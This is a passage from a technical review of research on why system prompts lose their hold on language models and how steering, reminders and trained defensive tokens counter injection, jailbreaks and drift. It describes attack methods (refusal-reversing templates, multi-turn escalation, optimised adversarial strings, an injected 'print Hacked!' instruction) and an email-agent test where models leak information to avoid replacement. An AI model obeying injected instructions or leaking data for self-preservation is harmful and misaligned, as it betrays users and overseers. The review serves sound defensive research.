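Guardieiro and colleagues explain both the gains and the over-focus with Logicbreaks, an earlier framework by an overlapping group of researchers. It treats a model as a reasoner that keeps a list of facts, each marked true or false, and applies if-then rules to them. A rule applies if its condition is marked true. At each step, the model attends equally to all the rules that apply and marks their conclusions true.

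Suppose that m rules from the instruction apply, along with k competing rules from everything else in the context. Without a boost, each rule gets a weight of 1/(m + k). Adding B to the logits of the instruction's rules changes the weights to

- exp(B) / (m·exp(B) + k) for each instruction rule, and
- 1 / (m·exp(B) + k) for each competing rule.

Now let a hostile rule try to erase a fact that is true, such as "the reply must be in French". It contributes −κ to that fact, where κ is the force of the attack. The model multiplies this by the rule's weight and by a fixed scale μ. A true fact has the value 1 and becomes false if its value falls to 1/3 or below, so the attack has to subtract at least 2/3. Apart from a small error term, it succeeds only if

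κ ≥ (2/3)·(m·exp(B) + k) / μ

Dividing this by the same expression with B = 0 shows how much the boost raises the force that an attack needs:

(m·exp(B) + k) / (m + k)

With B = 2, exp(B) is about 7.39. If five instruction rules compete with five others, the attack needs (36.9 + 5)/10 ≈ 4.2 times as much force. If one instruction rule competes with 999 others, the factor is (7.39 + 999)/1,000 ≈ 1.006, so the boost gives almost no protection.

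The instruction's share of attention before the boost is λ = m/(m + k), so the factor can also be written as 1 + (exp(B) − 1)·λ. A boost of a given size therefore protects an instruction least when dilution has already reduced its share. With five instruction rules and B = 2, the factor falls from 4.2 to 1.03 as the number of competing rules, k, rises from 5 to 1,000. In this model, k grows by at least one at every step because each new state joins the context.

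The same factor applies when an attack tries to make a false fact true. A third kind of attack stops an instruction rule from adding its conclusion. The guarantee against this attack has a different form and no longer holds when k is large enough, because even the boosted instruction then has too little weight to establish anything new.

A boost also weakens useful context by the same factor as an attack, since both reach the model as competing rules. With five rules on each side, a boost of B = 2 divides the weight of a detail in the user's question by 4.2. The theory explains over-focus as what happens when that detail contributes too little to make a new fact true, so the model answers as though the user had never mentioned it.

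Guardieiro and colleagues checked the predictions on a small model trained to apply such rules. They appended a hostile text and repeated it until the model failed. With a larger B, it took more repetitions to make the model forget a fact or suppress a rule. They could not reliably force a chosen false state on the model, so for that attack they measured how much the output still depended on the rest of the input. That dependence fell more slowly with a larger B. On clean inputs, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as B rose from 0 to 2.5.

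### Where real models depart from the theory

The calculation assumes that all applicable rules have the same logit and that all other rules have much lower logits. Real attention is very uneven. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens held 80% of the attention. A few tokens in a hostile message can therefore receive more attention than many tokens in an instruction, so counting the rules on each side doesn't predict the outcome.

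The theory also gives every rule's contribution the same scale, but in a real head, part of the boost may go to an attention sink inside the instruction. It describes only a single update, while a boost in a real model acts in many layers.

Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only simple if-then rules. "Answer only in French" fits this form. "Guard growth and ease pain" doesn't, because applying it requires judging what counts as growth or pain in each conversation. A hostile user may not need to overpower the instruction if some wording leads the model to treat it as irrelevant to the case. In the theory's terms, m is then zero, and the guarantee no longer covers that step.

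### Raising the contribution without raising attention

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its value vectors, so a researcher can also strengthen an instruction by enlarging its value vectors. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, using prompts in which the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, such as to answer in English and to answer in French. Without either intervention, three models followed the system message less than 18% of the time.

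The V-Steer method runs the prompt once and estimates how much each attention head contributes to the most likely first token. It selects the heads in which the user's conflicting instruction contributes more than the system's. In those heads, it multiplies the value vectors of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25 before the model writes its reply. The attention weights in a head stay the same unless changes in earlier layers alter them.

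V-Steer raised obedience to the system message to between 70% and 92%. Attention steering, tuned with the same effort, raised it to between 58% and 79%. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint." to the system message never raised it above 32%.

The choice of heads strongly affected the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the heads V-Steer selected gave 79% to 86%, editing a random half of all heads gave 59% to 69%, and editing only the unselected heads gave 5% to 16%, about as bad as no editing. Editing every head did about as well as editing the selected ones, but replies collapsed into repetition 14 times as often (still only 0.29% of cases).

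Much of this success depends on knowing which words conflict. In a simpler version, Zeng and colleagues strengthened the entire system message and weakened the entire user message. This lowered accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where the user message contains the question, from 66.1% to 57.6%. Strengthening only the system message reduced the loss to about two points, but obedience in the conflict test was then 42.5% instead of 82.9%.

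V-Steer also slows the model less than attention steering does. Fast attention software saves time by never storing the full table of attention weights. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) notes that this software doesn't work with methods that edit the table. In Zeng and colleagues' test, attention steering made each token take 2.4 times as long, while V-Steer added about 1%.

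### Amplifying the prompt's effect on the output

Contrastive decoding leaves the inside of the model alone and works on its final scores for the next token. Researchers originally used it to compare a strong model with a weak one and favour the tokens that the strong model preferred. A related method, classifier-free guidance, compares one model's scores with and without a prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, compare the scores under two system prompts: the one a developer wants the model to follow, and a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." They then compute

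z = z(system) + α·(z(system) − z(default))

Here z(system) and z(default) are the scores for every possible next token under the two prompts, and α is the "system prompt strength". When α = 0, the model follows its system prompt as usual.

Suppose a developer tells a model to talk like a six-year-old, and a user asks for the melting point of iron. Under this prompt, a precise answer scores 3 and a childlike one scores 2. Under the default prompt, they score 4 and 0. If these are the only two options, ordinary decoding gives the precise answer a probability of 73%. With α = 1, the precise answer scores 3 + (3 − 4) = 2 and the childlike one scores 2 + (2 − 0) = 4, so the childlike answer's probability is now 88%.

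Dong and colleagues tested five models. At an amplification strength of α = 1, strict accuracy on IFEval rose by 1.1 to 8.5 points. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

The effect was larger when the prompt conflicted with a model's training to be helpful. When told to act as a student who is bad at mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B still solved 91% of problems, but at α = 2 it solved 11%. But the same setting also cut its score from 92.5% to 75.5% when the prompt asked for a good student.

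The researchers also told models to answer only questions within one field, such as medicine. At α = 1, Llama 3.1 8B refused 61% of questions outside the field, up from 18%, but it accepted only 73% of questions inside it, down from 99%. Replacing the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything gave a better balance. At α = 3, the model then refused 63% of outside questions and still accepted 96% of those inside the field. With this setting, it refused fewer than 5% of outside questions that were disguised to trick it.

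The method roughly doubles the computation because the model processes the conversation under both prompts. It captures the system prompt's whole effect on the next token, including the effect of information copied from the prompt into later tokens. It amplifies the difference between the scores under the system prompt and those under the default prompt, so a developer can increase obedience without knowing how much attention the system prompt receives. If both prompts lead to the same scores, the difference is zero and no value of α changes the reply.

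## What long conversations do to a system prompt

A language model that follows its system prompt in its first reply may stop following it twenty replies later. Researchers call this gradual change instruction drift, and they have measured it in both older and newer models. The cause is less clear. The prompt's share of attention usually falls as a conversation grows, which probably accounts for some of the drift, but the content of the conversation and the length of the training texts also seem to matter.

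### Two chatbots in conversation

In 2024, Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy played the user and might have instructions to respond with lots of joy, while the copy under test had instructions to reply in French. To test whether the second copy still followed its system prompt at a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message in that round with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the chatbot answer again. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

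The 100 system prompts in the test set covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 conversations between chatbots with randomly paired prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it had never been given, presumably because it was imitating the other's messages. GPT-3.5's adherence to its prompt fell less, but still dropped by 10%.

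To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that one head of LLaMA2-7B gave to the prompt over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and fell sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had attended equally to every token, the share would have declined smoothly, regardless of who wrote them. The version trained with human feedback gave its prompt more attention than the base model did, but that share also declined.

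Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Each token's vector can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. A convex cone is the set of all arrows one can make by adding positive multiples of a few given arrows. Attention similarly adds value vectors with positive weights. Li and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer, the tokens a model writes stay close to the cone spanned by its system prompt, provided that the learned matrices don't turn vectors out of the cone. A user's tokens can point outside this cone, so each message widens it and the prompt's part of it becomes relatively smaller. On this account, the prompt's share of attention holds steady while the model writes and drops with each user message.

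Li and colleagues' proof only concerns where the vectors lie and leaves out the feed-forward blocks and normalisation. They extend it to attention weights by analogy. The result about users also assumes that their tokens point in random directions. If they did, about 33,000 tokens would almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space in a model whose vectors have 8,192 entries, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that real messages are not random. The flat stretches may be peculiar to the head they chose, since Yang and colleagues saw attention to a control prefix fall at every step in GPT-2 Medium.

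Li and colleagues call the link between falling attention and falling obedience a hypothesis and note that their measurements show only that the two occur together. They measured obedience in a chat model with 70 billion parameters, but attention in a single head of a different model with 7 billion.

### How fast the prompt's trace fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading inside the model directly. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same human-written text and compared the model's internal vectors along that text. Because the text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly as

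t^(−α)

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At ten times the distance, 20% to 28% of the difference therefore remained. Uniform dilution corresponds to α = 1 and would leave 10%.

Xiang then added a bias to the prompt's attention logits to cancel the dilution, which removed or reversed the fading. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that dilution causes the fading. However, Xiang measured the model's internal state, not whether it obeyed the prompt, and much of the work used a model with only 160 million parameters. The shared text also deliberately excludes the prompt's indirect effect through the model's own earlier replies, an effect that matters in real conversations.

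### Split-softmax

If drift comes from lost attention, restoring the attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, lets each head compute its attention weights as usual and then raises the prompt's share π to a power:

π′ = π^c, with c between 0 and 1

It multiplies the weight of each prompt token by π′/π and the weight of every other token by (1 − π′)/(1 − π). The weights still sum to 1, and the ratios within each group stay the same. With c = 0.5, a prompt's share of 4% rises to 20%, and the other tokens keep 83% of their weight. Smaller shares grow by a larger factor. Malthaner's directive, which has a logit advantage of 3 and competes with 100,000 other tokens, would see its share rise from 0.16% to 4%.

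Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods, classifier-free guidance and repeating the system prompt before user messages. They used LLaMA2-chat-70B and conversations of 16 turns. All three methods lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and stronger settings lowered it more, so the researchers compared how well the model followed the system prompt at equal drops in MMLU score. Split-softmax did as well as the other two or better. At one matched setting, classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but lost its advantage later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation, and repetition did better towards the end, though it took up much of the context.

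These results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't confirm it. Raising attention to an instruction also increases obedience in a single exchange, before any drift, so split-softmax could work even if drift had another cause. Xiang's experiments also suggest this. A boost that grew with the length of the context, to offset dilution, tended to improve obedience over several turns, but no more than a constant boost of the same average size. The growing boost also made models echo their instructions.

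### Unrelated text between the prompt and the request

Lowet and Kurzeja ran a stronger test in September 2026. They reasoned that if a system prompt works mainly through attention, its benefit should shrink as more text separates it from the request, while an intervention that acts at every token should be unaffected.

The researchers call their interventions of this kind constitutional adapters. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 advice conversations and stories in which an AI acts on the principles in Claude's constitution. It wrote a similar set from a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. The researchers trained a small addition to a model on each set, then subtracted the handbook version from the constitution version to isolate the effect of the values. They built some adapters as LoRAs and others as a steering vector in each layer, with a strength that varies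 from token to token, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's method. Neither set of documents contained harmful requests or jailbreaks.

Lowet and Kurzeja compared these adapters with two system prompts. The safety prompt had 64 words and told the model to refuse harmful requests and help fully with safe ones. The constitution prompt was an abridged constitution of about 7,700 tokens. They tried 20 versions of each and found no large differences among them.

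The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In short contexts, they covered four types of attack that fit in one message: rewording the request as a question about the past, hiding it in code, nesting it in an innocent-looking task, and using templates that tell the model to reverse its refusals. The safety prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 35% to 13%, the steering adapter to 11%, and the LoRA adapter to 4%. Nearly all of the LoRA adapter's advantage came from the refusal-reversing templates, and the safety prompt did about as well as the LoRA adapter against the other types.

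Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book, *The Horse in History*, between the system prompt and the attack. They used only the refusal-reversing templates, because padding alone had large effects on the other types. As the padding grew, the benefit of the system prompts shrank, and eventually the model resisted the attack less well with a system prompt than without one. The adapters remained effective at every length.

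### Pressure over several turns

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested the defences in conversations where an attacking model adapted to the replies. The table gives approximate percentages for Qwen3.5-4B, calculated from the reported changes and averaged over three training runs for each adapter. Lower is better in the first six rows.

| Test | No defence | Safety prompt | Constitution prompt | LoRA adapter | Steering adapter |
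|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks in one message | 35 | 13 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Single messages refined over several attempts | 44 | 26 | 19 | 3 | 14 |
| Gradual escalation over several turns | 99 | 96 | 99 | 75 | 84 |
| Approach through related subjects over several turns | 95 | 90 | 92 | 59 | 51 |
| Leaking information as an email agent | 39 | 41 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 5 | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |
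| Coding tasks passed | 46 | 44 | 45 | 25 | 38 |
| Correct tool calls | 78 | 77 | 72 | 64 | 65 |

Neither prompt helped much against pressure over several turns. The adapters helped more, but at least half of the attacks still succeeded. Distance from the prompt can't fully explain why the prompts were weak. In the second row, every attempt reached the model as a fresh message close to the system prompt, yet both prompts did much worse than the LoRA adapter. An attacker who can revise a request has an advantage even in a short context.

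The misalignment tests gave similar results. In one set, Claude Sonnet 5 played users and tools for up to 15 turns and tried to draw out six kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. Claude Opus 5 scored the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The average without a defence was 6.3. The safety prompt lowered it by about 0.6 points and the constitution prompt by 0.3, and Lowet and Kurzeja consider neither effect significant. The LoRA adapter lowered it by 2.4 points and the steering adapter by 3.5.

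In the leaking test, the model worked as an email agent and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid replacement. The constitution prompt nearly halved the rate of leaking, but the safety prompt made no difference. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that a constitution in the prompt can help when it is close to the relevant text. The prompt's content may also matter, since the safety prompt is about harmful requests, and in this test the model comes up with the harmful act itself.

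The steering adapter's success at preventing leaks may partly reflect worse tool use. Steering trained only on the careful-work handbook also cut leaking, to about 15%, but it cut correct tool calls by 33 percentage points. The test counts a leak only if it appears in a tool call, so a model that gets worse at using tools will have fewer leaks counted. This concern applies less to the LoRA adapter, because a LoRA trained on the handbook alone didn't reduce leaking.

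The LoRA adapter cut the share of coding tasks passed by almost half, and both adapters made the model refuse about a quarter of alarmingly worded but harmless requests. Scores for general knowledge and school mathematics fell by two to five points. The prompts had much smaller side effects, though Lowet and Kurzeja describe those of the adapters as moderate. In the three other models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, the effects mostly went in the same direction but were smaller and more variable.

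### Explanations other than attention

The padding test shows that a system prompt loses its benefit when a lot of text follows it. Dilution is one possible reason, and another is that safety training is weak in long contexts. Without a system prompt, Qwen3.5-4B resisted 45% of the attacks with no padding, 53% after 8,192 tokens of padding and 36% after 65,536. Lowet and Kurzeja cite earlier evidence of this kind, including *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which tested refusals after padding made of random tokens, unrelated books, relevant text or a mixture of other tasks.

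Weak safety training could explain the loss of the prompt's benefit only indirectly, because it would affect the model with or without a system prompt. A safety prompt relies on the model's trained ability to recognise a harmful request, refuse it, and obey a system message from far back in the context, and the model may have had little practice at this in long texts. *DIAL* (2026) provides some support. Its method steers every token towards a requested concept, so it doesn't depend on a distant instruction, but it still weakened over a conversation when trained only on single replies. With training on long contexts, it scored at least 1.33 throughout ten turns, against 0.75 at turn 10 without that training.

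Dilution also doesn't easily explain why the prompts became harmful. As a prompt's share of attention approaches zero, its benefit should too, so the model should behave as if it had no prompt. Something else must have made it do worse than that. Both prompts also included an instruction to be helpful, which may have kept its effect longer than the part about refusing, but Lowet and Kurzeja did not test this.

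Qwen3.5-4B also has linear-attention layers, where 65,000 tokens about horses could have weakened or overwritten the stored information from the system prompt, a different process from dilution. Placing the book before the system prompt instead of after it would help distinguish between these explanations, because the context would be just as long but the prompt would be close to the request.

A model may also break an instruction that it can still restate. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) proposes measuring this by having the model restate its constraints at the end of a conversation. The researchers count a case as "knows-but-violates" if the model restates them with at least 80% accuracy but its final proposal breaks one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in earlier studies of role-play, where models still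 described their persona consistently when asked, but their behaviour in free conversation moved away from it. The prompt's information was evidently still available, but attention could still have played a role, because a direct question about the persona probably produces queries that match the prompt's keys much better than ordinary conversation does.

The content of a conversation matters too. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused harmful requests, and the proportion of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by depth 11. Late in the conversations, the models' replies became less safe although the user's messages did not, so the latest message alone couldn't explain the decline. Earlier concessions were still in the context and may have served as precedents. According to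 the paper, however, a message that a classifier rates as safe may still pursue the harmful aim indirectly, so the evidence doesn't prove that accumulated context is the only cause.

### Drift in newer models

Better training has not removed drift. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested several recent models in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The models followed users' constraints less accurately as the conversations grew longer, whether the constraints stayed the same or changed along the way.

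Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. They copied the context of a real programming session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points. In each copy they asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A typical model replied that it had no preferences after the filler, but might choose Python after the coding session.

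A judge model rated how closely each reply kept to the usual manner of an assistant, from 0 to 3. Of the 23 models tested, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler of the same length, so length alone cannot explain the gap. Drift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, whereas dilution would produce a steady increase. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, which suggests that the models were responding to the general character of the material.

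The study shows that a manner trained into a model's weights can also drift. It doesn't measure obedience to a system prompt, and naming a favourite language does no harm. But the coding session also made some models less likely to obey a new instruction to output one command and nothing else. That instruction came at the end of the context, so distance couldn't have caused the decline.

### Reminders

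The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the symptoms in each four-turn stretch on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end, so most of the persona had disappeared.

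The researchers tried three kinds of message: a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, the full text of the persona prompt, and an instruction newly written by a monitoring model that had compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply. The researchers sent the two fixed messages on a schedule in some conversations, and only when the score had moved too far in others.

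| Message | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

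The reductions cover only the period after the second rating, when the messages could begin to work. Much of the decline came earlier, so even with the targeted instruction, the final score was 29% below the first. Sending messages at signs of drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. Across all the conversations combined, the full prompt did somewhat better than the short reminder, but Leins and colleagues consider this result tentative.

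Scheduled messages had only a brief effect. Scores hardly changed over intervals that contained a message and fell by about five points over those that did not, although the latter include the steep fall at the start. The 87% figure needs some caution because the monitoring model saw the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so it may have steered the student towards better questionnaire scores rather than a more faithful persona. If the targeted instruction worked better for other reasons, attention is probably only part of the problem, since the full prompt also put the persona back next to the reply.

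Ding and colleagues had more success with a single insertion, a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated the intended kind of answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, though placebo exchanges suggested that much of the effect came from a general reset of style rather than from the reminder. Reminders also combine well with steering. In the *DIAL* experiments, steering preserved a concept best when the instruction appeared only once. When the instruction appeared in every turn, combining it with steering worked best.

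### Rebuilding the context

Software can also change what the model reads before each reply. *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small classifier to find instructions that should apply to the whole conversation, such as beginning every reply with the letter O, and always puts them at the front of the context. It compares the other exchanges with the user's latest message. It keeps the most relevant exchanges in full, compresses the model's reply to eight vectors in the moderately relevant ones, and leaves out the rest.

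On a test of lasting instructions, Mistral-7B scored 5.76 with the full conversation and 8.18 with the rebuilt context. When Hong and colleagues selected exchanges by relevance but did not protect the instructions, the score fell to 1.95. An instruction about the letter O has little in common with a question about sport, so it was left out. Any system that trims old conversation by topic could lose instructions in the same way.

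The model's own replies caused much of the problem. With the instructions protected, the score was 6.63 when all of the replies were kept in full and 7.89 when all were discarded. This fits poorly with the geometric account of Li and colleagues, in which the user's tokens, not the model's, reduce attention to the prompt. *Rhea* attributes the problem to attention giving equal weight to every token, but softmax does not work that way, and the paper reports no attention weights. The improvement from discarding replies could come from less dilution of attention, fewer bad examples to imitate, or both.

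The October 2026 successor, *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), more cautiously proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the way software builds the context contributes to the decline. In conversations of more than 60 turns, it reports the same improvement in quality as *Rhea*, from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. The average response time fell from 27.3 seconds to 9.4, whereas the earlier system was slightly slower than the ordinary model. Quality also improved in two other models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on conversations of 5 to 12 turns.

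The weak point is the classifier, which missed about one in ten lasting instructions in the 2025 tests. In a simulation of such misses, the score for following instructions fell to about 2. A developer's system prompt avoids this risk because it is already identified, so the software can keep it at the front without relying on the classifier.

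## What a few tokens can and cannot specify

A few tokens can have a large effect on what a language model writes. Researchers have found prompts of ten tokens or fewer that change a model's next word to almost any likely alternative, and five specially trained vectors can stop most simple prompt injections. These results are the strongest evidence that short prompts can work, but they don't carry over to a short English sentence that has to govern whole conversations, because it leaves most decisions to the model's training.

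### Prompting as a control problem

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how an input can bring a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot, into a desired state. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, apply it to prompts. They fix a text x that the model must continue and allow up to k freely chosen tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens can produce:

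R(x, k) = all outputs y for which some prompt u, of at most k tokens, makes the model continue u + x with y

In this set-up the model always picks its most likely next token, so the same input always gives the same output.

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on what a prompt can do to the output of one attention head. Run the head on x alone and take its output vector at one position. Part of this vector points along the desired output, and the rest is at right angles to it. Let r be the length of the part at right angles. The prompt's tokens have to cancel that part exactly, and they cannot do so if

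r > k · exp(α) · V / g

Here V is the maximum length of a prompt token's value vector, and α is the maximum attention logit of a prompt token. Both depend on the head's matrices and the lengths of the token vectors. g is the sum of the exponentiated logits of x's own tokens. The inequality holds because, before softmax divides everything by the same total, k prompt tokens can supply at most k · exp(α) · V, while the text supplies g · r at right angles to the target.

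Suppose r is 2 and each prompt token can cancel at most 0.3. Six tokens can cancel at most 1.8, so no six-token prompt can reach the target. Seven could cancel up to 2.1, so the bound no longer rules the target out, although a suitable prompt may still not exist. The limit rises in proportion to k, so a longer prompt may reach outputs that a shorter one cannot. For the same r, the limit falls as x gets longer, because each extra token of x adds to g.

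The theorem covers a single attention head, so the researchers tested whole models by searching for prompts. They used Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, with short excerpts from the Wikitext dataset.

| Target for the next token | Reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the text | at least 97% of cases, all models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | at least 85% of cases, all models |
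| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% of cases, Falcon-7B |

A prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. The true success rates may be higher than measured, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

### From one word to a whole conversation

The search was given both the text and the target before it selected a prompt, and it could select a new prompt for every pair. A developer has to write one directive before the user has typed anything and then use it in every conversation. Being able to find a prompt for any given pair doesn't show that a single prompt would work for all of them.

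The experiment also steered only one token, after excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens in the main test. A 300-token reply involves 300 choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs and chatbot conversations to future work. A behavioural directive is easier to satisfy in one respect, because it allows many different replies instead of requiring a particular word. But it has to produce acceptable replies even to requests that its writer didn't anticipate.

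The prompts in the experiment also did not have to be sentences. For prompts of four tokens or more, the researchers used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string, using the model's gradients to choose which swaps to try. Its inventors used it to find strings that make safety-trained models produce objectionable content.

The definition of the reachable set applies to anyone who can add control tokens, not only to developers. Bhargava and colleagues point out that the system prompt can be the fixed text, with the control tokens coming after it. A user who can add ten well-chosen tokens may then have similar control over the next word, so the result gives a developer no advantage over an attacker.

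### Five tokens that resist prompt injection

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more practical demonstration. Suppose a user asks a model to correct the grammar of a text that ends with an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Hacked!". The model should correct the text without obeying the instruction.

Chen and colleagues add five new tokens before everything else in the context. Each token is a list of numbers, initially random, that they train on about 51,000 examples of ordinary tasks. Half of the examples have an instruction injected into the data. The target is always the model's own response to the version without the injection, so training adjusts the tokens to make the model answer as if the injection were absent. The model's weights don't change, so a developer who trusts the data can leave the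 tokens out and get the original model back.

The table compares them with two written defences. The reminder is a single sentence that tells the model not to obey any instructions in the data. The sandwich defence repeats the user's task after the data. The figures are attack success rates in percent, averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Test | No defence | Reminder | Sandwich | Five DefensiveTokens |
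|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 75 | 59 | 68 | 2 |
| SEP | 80 | 74 | 64 | 4 |
| TaskTracker | 27 | 27 | 11 | 0.2 |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40 | 33 | 40 | 11 |
| InjecAgent (agents that use software tools) | 27 | 33 | 13 | 5 |
| AlpacaFarm, optimised attack | 95 | 98 | 100 | 49 |

The reminder is a short, explicit prohibition of the kind that advocates of short directives might recommend. It helped on some tests, but in the agent test it made all four models more likely to obey the injection. One possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the reminder came before a long stretch of instructions about tools and retrieved text, and the models did not connect it with the command they encountered later.

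Adding five DefensiveTokens made the models only slightly less useful. The defended models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 in 29.7% of a judge model's comparisons, compared with 29.8% for the undefended models. On a second set of questions, with a different comparison model, the rate fell from 52.3% to 51.1%.

One trained token was sometimes enough to stop most attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced attack success on AlpacaFarm from 69% to 0.5%. In Falcon3 7B, one token left attack success at 70%, and five reduced it to 5%. Position also mattered. Five tokens trained for the start of the input left Llama 3.1's preference rate almost unchanged at 28.5%. Five trained for the end stopped every attack in that test but cut the preference rate to 5%. The opening position can therefore be valuable, at least for vectors that developers have trained for it.

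The optimised attack in the last row was adaptive, meaning the attacker knew the defensive vectors and searched for a string that worked against them. Nearly half of these attempts succeeded. Chen and colleagues also assume an honest user and hostile data, and they state that the defence doesn't apply to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

### Trained vectors and ordinary words

Each token in a written prompt gives the model one vector from a fixed list. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so one token conveys at most 17 bits and five convey at most 85. Five DefensiveTokens for the same model consist of 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers, each of which training can set to almost any value.

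Training moves these vectors far from anything in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values in a word's vector add up to 34 on average, while those in a DefensiveToken add up to 4,332. Chen and colleagues conclude that finding words with a similar effect is almost impossible. The difference in size doesn't establish this by itself, because the model rescales its vectors before each attention layer. However, no written sentence can put vectors like these into the context.

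The vectors were also trained for a precise purpose, on thousands of examples that defined what resisting an injection means, with a penalty when the model's answers got worse. The prompt "Guard growth and ease pain" has had no such training, so it works only through the meanings the model has already learned for those words.

Chen and colleagues also tried to optimise readable text. They used TextGrad, which has one language model propose better wordings for another, and ran it for 150 rounds on the same kind of data. On Llama 3 8B, the resulting prompt stopped all the simple attacks in AlpacaFarm, but the preference rate on SEP fell from 50% to 1%. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the preference rate on AlpacaFarm from 33% to 14%, and simple attacks succeeded 98% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. A better search might find a better prompt, but these failures show that the success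 of five trained vectors isn't evidence that five English words would work too.

### One rule in a short file or a long one

If brevity itself makes a written instruction more effective, the same rule should work better in a short text than in a long one. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads a file of project instructions at the start of each session. McMillan's file told it to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", and otherwise held material typical of such files. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 sessions per version of the file.

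| Length of file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The differences in compliance between file lengths are small enough to be due to chance, and the shortest file had the lowest rate. Moving the instruction within a 250-line file also made no clear difference, with compliance at 67.7% when it was at the top and 61.8% when it was at the bottom. The model never added the comment without the file, so the instruction did have an effect. But the model didn't follow this easily understood, one-line instruction in about a third of functions.

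The coding task affected compliance much more than the file did. Compliance ranged from 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 84% when it wrote a button. Compliance also tended to decline as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

The study had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of length, so length may still have a modest effect. A coding session also fills the context with source code and command output, so cutting even 500 lines may hardly raise the attention on the lines that remain. The result agrees with Lowet and Kurzeja's comparison, in which the short safety prompt and the long constitution prompt did about equally well against fixed, single-message attacks.

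### Many rules at once

A long prompt often contains many rules that a reply must follow at once, and the evidence on this point favours shorter prompts. If a model obeys each of seven rules 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will obey all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

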